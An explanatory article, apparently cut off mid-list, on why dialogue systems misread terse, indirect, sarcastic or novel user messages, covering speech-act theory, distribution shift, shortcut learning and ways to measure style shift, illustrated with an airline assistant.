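# How dialogue systems fail when users speak in styles missing from their training data

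## What an unseen conversational style is

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, written or spoken. Companies use dialogue systems to answer customers, book travel and sort complaints, and general-purpose assistants built on large language models are dialogue systems too. Nearly all of them learn from example messages that developers collect from some group of people, such as a firm's past customers or paid annotators, and they pick up how that group phrases things. A conversational style is unseen when the examples contain little or no use of it. A user who speaks or writes in that style may make an ordinary request and still get the wrong response.

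Consider an airline's support assistant that learned from polite, complete sentences. Five passengers write to it:

- "I would like to cancel my booking, please"
- "cancel. 6 June"
- "So I guess I'm not flying on Friday"
- "Great, another three-hour wait"
- "I'm only telling you so it's on record"

Only the first of the five resembles the training examples, though an experienced human agent would probably cope with them all, perhaps after asking a question or two. The other four are unfamiliar for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason. For instance, adding terse examples to the training data will not supply a missing label.

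### How a dialogue system learns

The simplest airline assistant contains an intent recogniser, a program that assigns each message a task-specific goal, called an intent. The developers first choose a list of intent labels, such as "cancel booking", "change date", "complaint" and "thanks". Annotators then read thousands of past messages and attach one label to each. Every training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the message and y is the label the annotator chose.

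Given x, the model computes a probability for each label on the list, and the probabilities add up to one. The training program compares this output with the annotator's label by computing a loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, which are the model's only source of information about passengers.

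Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, then train it further on data for a particular job, which is called fine-tuning. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) describes the common setup. The model reads the message with a special marker at the front, and its last layer computes a vector for that marker. A small added layer, the classification head, turns the vector into label probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning shapes the vector to tell the listed labels apart, so it may not be good for detecting that a message resembles nothing in the training data.

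An assistant built on a large language model is trained in much the same way as the recogniser. It is first trained on a large body of text, then fine-tuned on example conversations and often on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. The early stages use the same loss as the recogniser, but apply it to the next word or piece of a word instead of a label. Because the assistant produces free text, it can at least reply to a kind of message that nobody anticipated. Its first body of text will also have contained plenty of terse and sarcastic writing, so a style is more often rare in the fine-tuning conversations than absent from all of its training data.

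The contrast shrinks when the assistant has to act. An airline typically connects its assistant to a handful of functions (cancel, rebook, refund), and choosing among them is a labelling problem again. Errors are harder to count when the output is free text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robust accuracy for fixed labels as the share of correct predictions on data from a different distribution than the training data. For generated text, it names the lack of a reliable measure of quality as a major challenge.

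### What people do by saying things

Labels such as "complaint" and "thanks" name speech acts, which are things a speaker does by saying something, such as requesting, promising or refusing. The philosopher J. L. Austin made these acts the subject of *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). The same sentence can be used for different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which a manager could say as a prediction, a command or a threat. The content stays the same, but each use has a different force, which is the way the speaker means the content to be taken.

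John Searle developed Austin's idea into a more systematic theory. He and Daniel Vanderveken described force by seven features, including the aim of the act, its strength and the role in which the speaker performs it. Requesting and insisting have the same aim but differ in strength. Asserting and testifying both describe how things are, but a person testifies as a witness. Researchers use the term "dialogue acts" for the labels that annotators give to speech acts in a corpus of conversations, and any such set of labels makes far fewer distinctions than the theory does.

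In an indirect speech act, a speaker performs one speech act by performing another. A diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" requests the salt by asking a question about ability. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979) treats the request as depending on the literal question. Listeners may respond to both meanings or only to the request. Asked "Can you tell me what time it is?", a passer-by can say "Yes, I can, it's six" or just "It's six". In an experiment by another researcher that Clark cites, 31 of 61 students responded to both meanings. Saying only "Yes, I can" is inadequate because it leaves the request unanswered. An airline assistant makes this mistake if it replies "Yes" to "Can you cancel my booking?" and then waits.

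Clark also observes that some wordings are more idiomatic than others. English speakers conventionally request salt by asking "Could you pass the salt?", not by asking whether the listener is currently able to hand it over. Established forms are common enough for a model to learn them much as it learns direct requests. "So I guess I'm not flying on Friday" is not an established way to make a request, so the listener has to work out what the passenger wants.

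Paul Grice explained how listeners work out what a speaker implies. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." She has told him that she is not going, though her sentence does not mean that. Grice called this implied meaning implicature. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) assumes that speakers normally cooperate, each contributing what the conversation's purpose requires at that stage. He describes four groups of maxims for doing so: speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Barb's answer would be irrelevant unless work kept her from the party, so Alan concludes that it does.

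A speaker can also break a maxim so openly that the listener looks for another meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a truck driver in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher, "The weather's lovely." He means that it is terrible, but a dispatcher who took him literally might expect him to arrive on time.

Implied meaning makes messages harder to label because it varies with context and the speaker can withdraw it. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing today, the same four words would have implied only that she was going to work. If Barb had added that she might be able to leave early, her reply would no longer have implied that she was staying away.

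Philosophers also disagree about how many indirect speech acts there are. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* argues that they are less common than they look. For example, someone who asks a smoker whether he intends to quit probably hopes that he will, but may not be suggesting it. Rod Bertolet goes further and argues that we never need to assume a second speech act, and that the listener merely picks up a sign of what the speaker wants. This dispute matters for the airline's assistant, which may cancel the flight if the passenger who guesses that she is not flying has requested a cancellation, but should offer to cancel and wait for her answer if she has only revealed a wish.

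### Style shift, meaning shift and new speech acts

The training distribution is the mix of utterances, contexts and labels from which a model learned. Probability theory splits it into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often each message x arrives. P(y|x) describes what a message means, as the probability of each label y given that message. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution the deployed system receives. Inputs drawn from a distribution other than the training one are out-of-distribution, and the rest are in-distribution.

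Textbooks distinguish covariate shift, in which P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same, from concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes, so that the same message now needs a different label. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift the same way. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for any change in P(x). It distinguishes this from label shift, a change in P(y), the overall frequency of each label. A storm that doubles the number of cancellations would produce a label shift even if every passenger wrote as before.

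A style shift occurs when the user does a familiar thing in unfamiliar wording. The correct label stays the same, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. It is close to what Arora, Huang and He (2021) call background shift in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They divide a text into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which do not. Formally, the background features φ_b are independent of the label y, so P(φ_b | y) = P(φ_b). Film reviews and book reviews share words of praise such as "best" but differ in background words such as "movie" and "book". Style and formality also count as background.

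Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this independence is a simplification, and it often fails in customer service. If angry passengers write shorter messages than contented ones, for example, message length helps predict the label. Li and colleagues note that groups of people can express emotion differently, and that a change of population may alter background and semantic features together.

A shift in the data does not always cause errors. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model since superseded by much larger ones, to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. It scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. But when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's score fell from 90.1% to 77.9% when the genre changed.

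In a meaning shift, familiar wording performs a different act, so the correct label changes. Sarcasm is the standard example. Textbooks call this concept shift. It does not fit well into the division between background and semantic features, because both of those shifts concern how often features occur. The airline's new passengers may use "Great" as often as the old ones did, but to complain rather than to give thanks. The type of shift also depends on what the model receives as input. If x is the sentence alone, P(y|x) has changed. If x also includes the flight record, which shows a three-hour delay, then "Great" alongside a long delay may always have signalled a complaint, and the training data simply lacked that combination. In that case, the same message counts as covariate shift.

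The remaining case is the new speech act, where the user does something for which the system has no label. Covariate shift and concept shift both assume a fixed list of labels, so neither term fits well. Arora and colleagues use "semantic shift" for the appearance of unseen classes, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the term the same way. The term can be confusing because here it refers to new categories, not to new meanings for old words. It also covers more than new speech acts. In their example, a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. The message is out of scope, meaning that it matches none of the supported intents, but requesting is an act the system handles every day.

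### What the misreadings cost

The airline's five messages fall out as follows.

| Message | What the passenger is doing | Kind of shift | A wrong reading and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to cancel my booking, please" | Requesting a cancellation | None | Unlikely, since the training data contain this form |
| "cancel. 6 June" | Requesting a cancellation | Style shift | The assistant takes 6 June for a new travel date and rebooks. The passenger holds a ticket she does not want. |
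| "So I guess I'm not flying on Friday" | Requesting a cancellation indirectly | Style shift, close to meaning shift | The assistant treats it as a passing remark. The refund deadline goes by. |
| "Great, another three-hour wait" | Complaining | Meaning shift | The assistant logs it as thanks and closes the chat. The passenger gets no help with the delay. |
| "I'm only telling you so it's on record" | Putting a fact on record | New speech act | The assistant opens a claim she did not ask for, or files nothing. She later has no proof that she reported it. |

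The meaning of the remark in the third row depends on the preceding conversation. If the passenger has just asked what refund she would get, her remark amounts to a request to cancel, and because the training data contain nothing of that form, it is a style shift. If the data had contained many similar sentences from people checking their itinerary, all labelled as enquiries, it would be a meaning shift. Without the question about the refund, she might be reacting to news that the airline had cancelled the flight, and would want another one. Acting too fast is risky here as well, because she can still withdraw the implied request by adding "unless you have something on Saturday", and a cancelled seat may be hard to get back.

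Real messages also mix the kinds of shift. "Great, another three-hour wait" reverses the usual meaning of "Great" and is also a clipped fragment, unlike the polite sentences in the assistant's training data. Arora and colleagues classify mixed cases by the most prominent shift, which is workable as long as nobody expects a single repair to address every shift in the message.

How the system fails on the last message depends on the software. Suppose the passenger has just described how baggage staff handled her wheelchair. She is closer to testifying than to complaining, and she wants the airline to keep her account. A recogniser with a fixed list of labels will probably file her message under "complaint", unless it can detect that no label fits. A language-model assistant may thank her warmly for letting the airline know but store nothing, and neither she nor anyone who reads the transcript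 would notice the failure.

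## Why a trained model misreads an unfamiliar form

The airline's recogniser can misread the message "cancel. 6 June" even though the word "cancel" states what the passenger wants. Training lowers the average loss over the example pairs, and using any feature of the wording that helps predict the label lowers that loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with cancelling.

### Politeness as a cue

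*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from outside it. In one of its examples, an image classifier recognises cows in ordinary photographs but not a cow on a beach. Most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, so the classifier could identify them by detecting grass.

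In customer messages, politeness can play the part of the grass. Take a small invented classifier for "cancel booking". It starts from a bias of −2.0, then adds 1.5 if the message contains "cancel", 1.2 for "I would like to" and 0.8 for "please". The logistic function turns the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Message | Total z | Probability of "cancel booking" |
|---|---|---|
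| "I would like to cancel my booking, please" | −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "I would like to change my seat, please" | −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.0 | 0.50 |
| "cancel. 6 June" | −2.0 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "So I guess I'm not flying on Friday" | −2.0 | 0.12 |

If the assistant acts on probabilities above 0.5, only the first passenger gets her cancellation. A polite request about a seat scores higher than a terse request to cancel. The indirect request contains none of the three phrases, so it gets the same 0.12 as an empty message, and adjusting the three weights cannot change that.

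After each training example, the program adds η(y − p) to the weight of every phrase in the message, where y is 1 for a cancellation and 0 for anything else, p is the classifier's current probability and η is a small step size. When "cancel" and "please" appear together in a cancellation, their weights rise by the same amount. The weight of "please" falls only when the word appears in another kind of message, such as a complaint or seat request. If nearly all the polite requests in the airline's data were cancellations, few such messages exist and "please" keeps its weight.

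The step also shrinks as p approaches 1. Once the three phrases together identify the polite cancellations, a larger weight on "cancel" would barely reduce the loss, although the classifier needs one to recognize cancellations from terse passengers. Similarly, according to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual classification loss tends to make neural networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

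Text datasets contain many of these cues. Li and colleagues describe annotators who were asked to contradict given sentences and mostly did so by negating them, so models learned to predict "contradiction" from words such as "no" and "never". Style can also become a cue. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite texts from an emotion dataset in formal or casual English. They tied formality to the label, making none of the "neutral" texts formal, about a third of the "amusement" texts, two-thirds of the "joy" texts and all of the "excitement" texts. BERT, a 2018 language model since superseded, classified 89.1% of test texts correctly when they followed this pattern, but only 30.2% when the researchers reversed it. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the true label of some texts, but both test sets contained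 rewritten text, so this can hardly explain the 59-point drop.

### A list with no place for the message

"I'm only telling you so it's on record" fits none of the airline's labels. A recogniser with several labels computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the recogniser has three labels and this message produces logits of 2.0 for "complaint", 0.5 for "change date" and 0.1 for "cancel booking". The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to about 10.14. Dividing each by that sum gives 73% for "complaint", 16% for "change date" and 11% for "cancel booking".

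That 73% only measures how one label scores relative to the others. Subtracting 10 from every logit, giving −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9, leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax cancels any constant added to all of them. A message with hardly any evidence for any label can therefore produce the same confidence as a message with strong evidence for one. Training doesn't correct this, because every training example had a label from the list, so the loss never penalised the model for being confident about a message that fits none of the labels.

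Image networks fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, though it resembles nothing in their training data. They explain that such training teaches a network whatever features separate the categories in the dataset, but not what a realistic guitar looks like. If the airline passes only low-confidence messages to a human agent, it may therefore never pass on the message from the passenger who wants her account on record.

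Separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per label, can at least reject every label. But they can still rely on shortcuts, so a new kind of message may score well because it contains "I would like to" and "please."

### Information outside the message

A classifier that receives each message on its own must give the same answer whenever the text is the same. For example, an airline passenger who writes "Great, three hours" may be grateful for the time to change planes or complaining about a delay. If 70% of the passengers who write this are grateful and 30% are complaining, the best possible classifier gives "thanks" a probability of 0.7, chooses it every time and is wrong about 30% of these messages. More examples of the same kind would only make the 0.7 more exact. The flight record would show which passengers were delayed, but the classifier doesn't receive it.

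To interpret "So I guess I'm not flying on Friday", the recogniser needs the turn before it. Developers can feed it the whole conversation, but this works only if the training examples include similar remarks after different turns. If the remark always had the same label in training, the model can predict that label from the text alone, without learning to use the history. The history can also contain the assistant's earlier misreadings, which is one way errors build up over a conversation.

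Transcribing speech with software removes further information. A listener may easily hear whether "great" is flat or exaggerated, but the transcript shows the same word either way.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The invented classifier is not the only one that would fit the airline's data. Give "cancel" a weight of 3.5, set both politeness weights to zero and keep the bias at −2.0. The polite request still scores 0.82, but "cancel. 6 June" now scores 0.82 as well. If every cancellation in the data contained all three phrases and no other message contained any of them, the two classifiers would agree on every example, and a test on held-out messages from the same source could not tell them apart. (The indirect request still scores 0.12 with either set of weights.)

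*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with about equally good scores on held-out data from the training domain. The paper distinguishes this from structural failure, where a misleading cue is so informative in the training domain that a model must use it to get the best score there. For example, one study it cites found that a skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. With underspecification, a model that ignores the misleading cue can score just as well, but training may not produce that model.

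*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how much models trained on the same data can differ. In the experiment, BERT was fine-tuned 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies differed only in the random starting values of the classification layer and the random batching of examples. It also cites later work which found that the copies that did well on such pairs and the copies that failed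 had settled in separate low-loss regions, so they had reached different solutions, not noisy versions of the same one.

D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment with five separately pretrained copies of a larger BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while scores on tests with misspellings, added negations or misleading word overlap varied much more. Choosing the model with the highest ordinary accuracy would have helped little, because the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on these tests was 0.07 for the test that includes swapped subjects and objects, 0.17 for added negations and 0.40 for misspellings. The tests were also mostly weakly correlated with one another, so a model that does well on misspellings may still do poorly on the others.

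Both experiments used BERT, and the size of the spread may differ in current models. Whatever the size, if the airline retrains its recogniser and gets the same accuracy, the new version may still handle terse passengers' messages differently, so a test on terse messages applies only to the version tested.

### A limit on the error

Learning theory gives an upper limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution the source S and the distribution in use the target T. For any classifier h from a family of classifiers H, leaving out a correction for finite samples, they prove that

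ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target messages that h gets wrong. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on source messages and at some rate on target messages. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

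The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target messages.
2. That rate exceeds their disagreement on source messages by at most ½ d, by the definition of d.
3. Their disagreement on source messages is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

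The two cancellation classifiers agree on all of the airline's old messages. Suppose that 30% of new messages are terse cancellations like "cancel. 6 June" and the rest resemble the old ones. The classifiers disagree on those 30%, so d is 0.6. If neither makes errors on the old messages, the source error is zero. λ is also zero, because the classifier that relies on "cancel" alone makes no errors on the new messages either. The bound is then 0 + 0.3 + 0, or 30%. The classifier that relies on politeness gets every terse message wrong, so its error equals the bound. The same bound applies to the other classifier, but its actual error is zero.

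More varied wording in the training data can reduce the divergence. If terse cancellations also made up 30% of the training messages, the source and target distributions would match and d would fall to zero. Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to separate old messages from new ones. Fewer classification mistakes indicate a larger divergence.

Sarcasm affects λ instead. For example, certain texts beginning with "Great" might make up 10% of the old messages (the source), where they mean thanks, and 20% of the new ones (the target), where they are complaints. A classifier that uses only the text must give them the same label in both sets. "Thanks" is wrong for 20% of the target and "complaint" is wrong for 10% of the source, so λ is at least 0.10 no matter how many phrasings the developers add. Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling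 between domains to be small in practice, a reasonable assumption for spam filtering but not for sarcasm. They note that when λ is large, nobody can hope to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone.

Adding the flight record to the input turns the problem into a covariate shift. One rule can then work for both groups of passengers, so λ can fall, though the divergence may rise. A covariate shift is a better problem to have because new labelled examples can fix it.

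The published theorem covers two labels, but the argument uses only rates of disagreement, so it also applies to longer lists. For a new speech act, every label on the list is wrong, so the full share of such messages counts toward λ. Only changing the list or letting the system abstain would help.

None of this predicts how much accuracy a system will lose. The RoBERTa model that Arora and colleagues trained on film reviews did slightly better on reviews of businesses, even though the vocabulary had changed. For large neural networks, the bound is often too high to be useful. The family of classifiers is so flexible that some pair will agree on nearly all the old messages and disagree on nearly all the new ones. This brings d close to its maximum of 2 and raises the bound to 100% error or more.

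### What large-scale pretraining changes

There is a good case that scale removes most of the problem. A large language model is pretrained on varied writing, so it may already represent "cancel. 6 June" and the polite request as much the same thing, and a rule learned from one would then extend to the other. It can also read the whole conversation. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that BERT and GPT-2 still relied on shortcuts despite pretraining, but both models are tiny by current standards.

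The controlled experiments in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this view. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The instruction-tuned models completed facts in the original wording with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.94 at all three sizes. On paraphrases, accuracy fell to 0.53 for the smallest model, 0.75 for the middle one and 0.84 for the largest. Paraphrasing a familiar request is a style shift, and the drop in accuracy it caused shrank from 0.40 in the smallest model to 0.10 in the largest.

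The same models had nonetheless learned to use form in place of meaning. When country facts appeared in a pattern that belonged to another type of fact, accuracy fell to 0.42, 0.51 and 0.40, and larger models did no better. Accuracy stayed at 0.90 or above when key words were replaced with their opposites but the familiar pattern was kept. Larger models were better at handling familiar content in new wordings, but familiar wording still triggered the usual answer when the meaning had changed. Sarcasm is closer to this second problem.

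Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, rewriting sentences in patterns from another domain, with synonyms for the original words, lowered OLMo-2 7B's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.46 but that of the much larger Llama 4 Maverick only from 0.84 to 0.81. On a sentiment dataset, the same swap raised Llama 4's accuracy on paraphrases from 0.50 to 0.67 but lowered its accuracy on sentences with reversed words from 0.67 to 0.22. GPT-4o's results on that dataset also suggested a link between form and subject. Newer versions of all these models have since been released.

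Larger models can still be misled when the misleading cue is formality itself. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with three Llama models and scored them by macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the labels. On the emotion texts, reversing the pattern lowered BERT's score by 0.49 and each Llama model's by between 0.3 and 0.4. On restaurant and business reviews, BERT lost about 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 0.03, the 13-billion version lost 0.10, and the newer Llama 3 8B lost 0.25, more than BERT. The researchers suggest that stronger models may be better at picking up subtle features, including misleading ones. The results are evidence against a simple rule about size, but these models are now old, so the figures are a weaker guide to current systems.

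General assistants are also still sensitive to tone. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) varied the politeness of multiple-choice questions for four well-known language models. The effect on performance differed between models, and ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5-nano did best on neutral wording. The paper offers only conjecture about the mechanism, and choosing an answer to a test question is quite different from recognising what a customer wants.

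Pretraining also covers some styles better than others. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* notes that language models learn from writing and from scripted film and television speech, with little access to unscripted conversation. The essay doesn't measure how this affects understanding, but the gap matters most for voice assistants, whose users interrupt themselves and change direction mid-sentence.

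Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also bring the weakness back. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced this inside GPT-2, a 2019 model, as it learned to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering 0.3% of the training set. When they put the names into test reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every such test review.

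Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the model's internal activations for an actor's name with those for a neutral name, one component at a time, and recorded how the prediction changed. An early layer retrieved information about the name. A few attention heads, the components that move information between words, then passed a signal for "positive" or "negative" to the position where the model gives its answer. The researchers conclude that these heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching them off cut the effect of the names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. The researchers caution that other shortcuts may work differently inside a model, and politeness differs from a name in being spread over a sentence.

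Work on larger language models also points to fine-tuning as a cause. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models fine-tuned on fixed instruction templates kept applying the meanings they had learned even when the instructions changed. Varying the prompts during training largely removed the problem without lowering in-distribution performance. Matching the users' style may not be enough. When *Mind the Gap* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B only on terse rewrites that resembled real messages to assistants, accuracy on the real messages fell by 2.6%. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise treats fine-tuning as a stage where models can pick up misleading cues, and reports a way to remove those cues while keeping the underlying information.

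The airline's risk therefore depends on how it adapts the model. A general assistant may well understand "cancel. 6 June". But if the airline fine-tunes it on past conversations to choose between cancelling, rebooking and refunding, and nearly all the cancellation requests in them are polite, the model can again learn to treat "please" as a sign that the customer wants to cancel.

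## Measuring how users' language differs from the training data

The airline's developers can find out whether passengers write differently from the training examples by comparing two samples of messages. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of training messages and a random sample of recent live messages.
2. Score each message for style, or group messages with similar wording, using the same method on both samples.
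3. Compare how common each style is in the two samples.
4. Have people label live messages from each style group with the correct intent, then compare the system's accuracy between groups.

The sample of live conversations should come from all traffic. Conversations that ended in a complaint are easier to collect, but they contain more failures than usual and may differ in style from the rest.

A simple score, such as message length or the presence of "please", is enough to test whether users' style differs from the training data in one particular way. Clustering can reveal styles that nobody thought to look for, but grouping messages by general similarity tends to sort them by topic, so polite and terse refund messages end up together. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) addresses this by separating how people ask from what they ask for. In 211,414 requests to ChatGPT, a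 language model marked the words that stated the task, gave background or assigned the chatbot a role. The researchers replaced those words with placeholders and passed the rest through an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors. They could then match a request to the nearest of 40 common phrasings.

This method turns "I would like to cancel my booking, please" into "I would like to REQUEST, please", and "cancel. 6 June" into "REQUEST. CONTEXT". The two messages fall into different groups even though both passengers want to cancel. The method covers only requests, so "Great, another three-hour wait" would need a different one.

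### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of the airline's training messages are polite and 20% are terse, but that live traffic is 30% polite and 70% terse. The recogniser is right on 95% of polite messages and 70% of terse ones. Its overall accuracy on each mix is

Training mix: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Live mix: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%

The recogniser and its accuracy on each style are unchanged. With two groups, the fall in overall accuracy is the change in the terse share multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the groups, or 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 percentage points.

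The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses the difference between the two mixes as one number. For each style s, it takes the logarithm of the live share divided by the training share, then averages these logarithms using the live shares as weights:

KL(live ‖ training) = Σ live(s) · ln(live(s) / training(s))

= 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ −0.29 + 0.88 ≈ 0.58 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The divergence between identical mixes is zero. The order of comparison matters, because the divergence of training from live traffic is 0.53 nats, which differs from the divergence of live traffic from training.

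The formula does not include accuracy. If the recogniser also scored 95% on terse messages, the divergence would still be 0.58 nats, but overall accuracy would be 95% on both mixes. Conversely, a shift in meaning, such as sarcasm, can lower accuracy while the divergence stays at zero. The developers therefore need the fourth step whatever the size of the measured shift.

Accuracy by group also helps developers diagnose a drop in accuracy. If they measured 95% on polite messages and 70% on terse ones, using held-out messages from the old source, the new mix alone would give an overall accuracy of 77.5%. If live accuracy is 74%, the remaining 3.5-point drop must come from changes within the groups, such as a new kind of terse message or a shift in meaning. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which users get the most errors. In the example, terse passengers get a wrong result six times as often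 as polite ones. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) warns of this kind of unfairness in systems that respond only to particular patterns of politeness.

A random sample of 200 live messages would contain only about 60 polite ones. It is better to label equal numbers from each group and then weight the results by each group's share of traffic. Even with 200 terse messages, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to establish a 25-point gap but not a 5-point one.

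### What the usual measures miss

KL divergence requires a list of styles, and it can't be computed when users write in a style that never appears in the training sample, because the formula then divides by zero. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses measures that work directly on the text, including MAUVE, perplexity and n-gram overlap.

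MAUVE was designed to compare machine-written text with human writing. Given two samples of messages, it converts each message into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and calculates what share of each sample falls in each cluster. Comparing the two distributions directly can give infinite values, so MAUVE mixes them in varying proportions and computes how far each original distribution is from each mixture. Plotting these distances gives a curve, and the area under it is the score, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions with almost no overlap.

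Another common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages how far each distribution diverges from an even mixture of the two. For the airline, that mixture is 55% polite and 45% terse. The training mix diverges from it by 0.14 nats and the live mix by 0.13, for an average of about 0.13 nats.

Developers cannot tell from a low MAUVE score what has changed. Passengers may have become terser, switched to Spanish or started asking about baggage, and the vectors reflect all of these changes. How much each change affects the score depends on the model that produced the vectors. MAUVE also compares messages without their correct labels, so it can miss a meaning shift entirely.

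Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each word or piece of a word, so a model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Developers could fine-tune a model on the training messages and compute its perplexity on live ones. But pretraining has already made most styles fairly predictable to a large model. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that this is why perplexity barely separated shifted prompts from random samples in their data. In one set of comparisons, perplexity was slightly lower for the shifted prompts than for the random samples, although MAUVE indicated a clear shift. Perplexity can also exaggerate a shift when messages are terse, because the opening words of any message are hard to predict and make up most of a terse one.

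Measures of n-gram overlap count how many n-grams, or runs of n words, two texts share. Seegmiller and Preum used one such measure, BLEU, which was originally a score for machine translation. It combines the overlap for runs of one to four words and penalises differences in length. The score falls when vocabulary or phrasing changes, even if the meaning stays the same. For example, "Cancel. 6 June" and "Please call off my flight next Friday" can be the same request but share no words. Sincere and sarcastic uses of "Great, three hours" overlap completely despite their different meanings.

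Measures based on embeddings may barely register a change of tone that word overlap shows clearly. *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) presents 15,727 synthetic conversations in which a user asks a chatbot to draft an email or post and then requests five revisions. Some requests ask for a change of tone, which the dataset calls drift, though it is the draft's tone that changes, not the user's. Consecutive drafts had an average two-word overlap of 0.19 when the tone changed, compared with 0.40 for other revisions. Similarity in meaning, measured with embeddings, averaged 0.90 over all revisions. The paper does not report this separately for changes of tone, but they made up about 60% of the revisions, so similarity probably stayed high for them too.

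Overlap also depends on the kind of text. A change of tone lowered the two-word overlap from 0.37 to 0.28 in business emails, but from 0.51 to 0.16 in LinkedIn posts. A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The airline can get one by randomly splitting its training sample in two and comparing the halves.

### Shift and harm in real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum call their test LENS. It uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept only the opening prompts that a classifier had identified as English, with the replies, and divided them in three ways:

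- by time, into 12 periods of equal size
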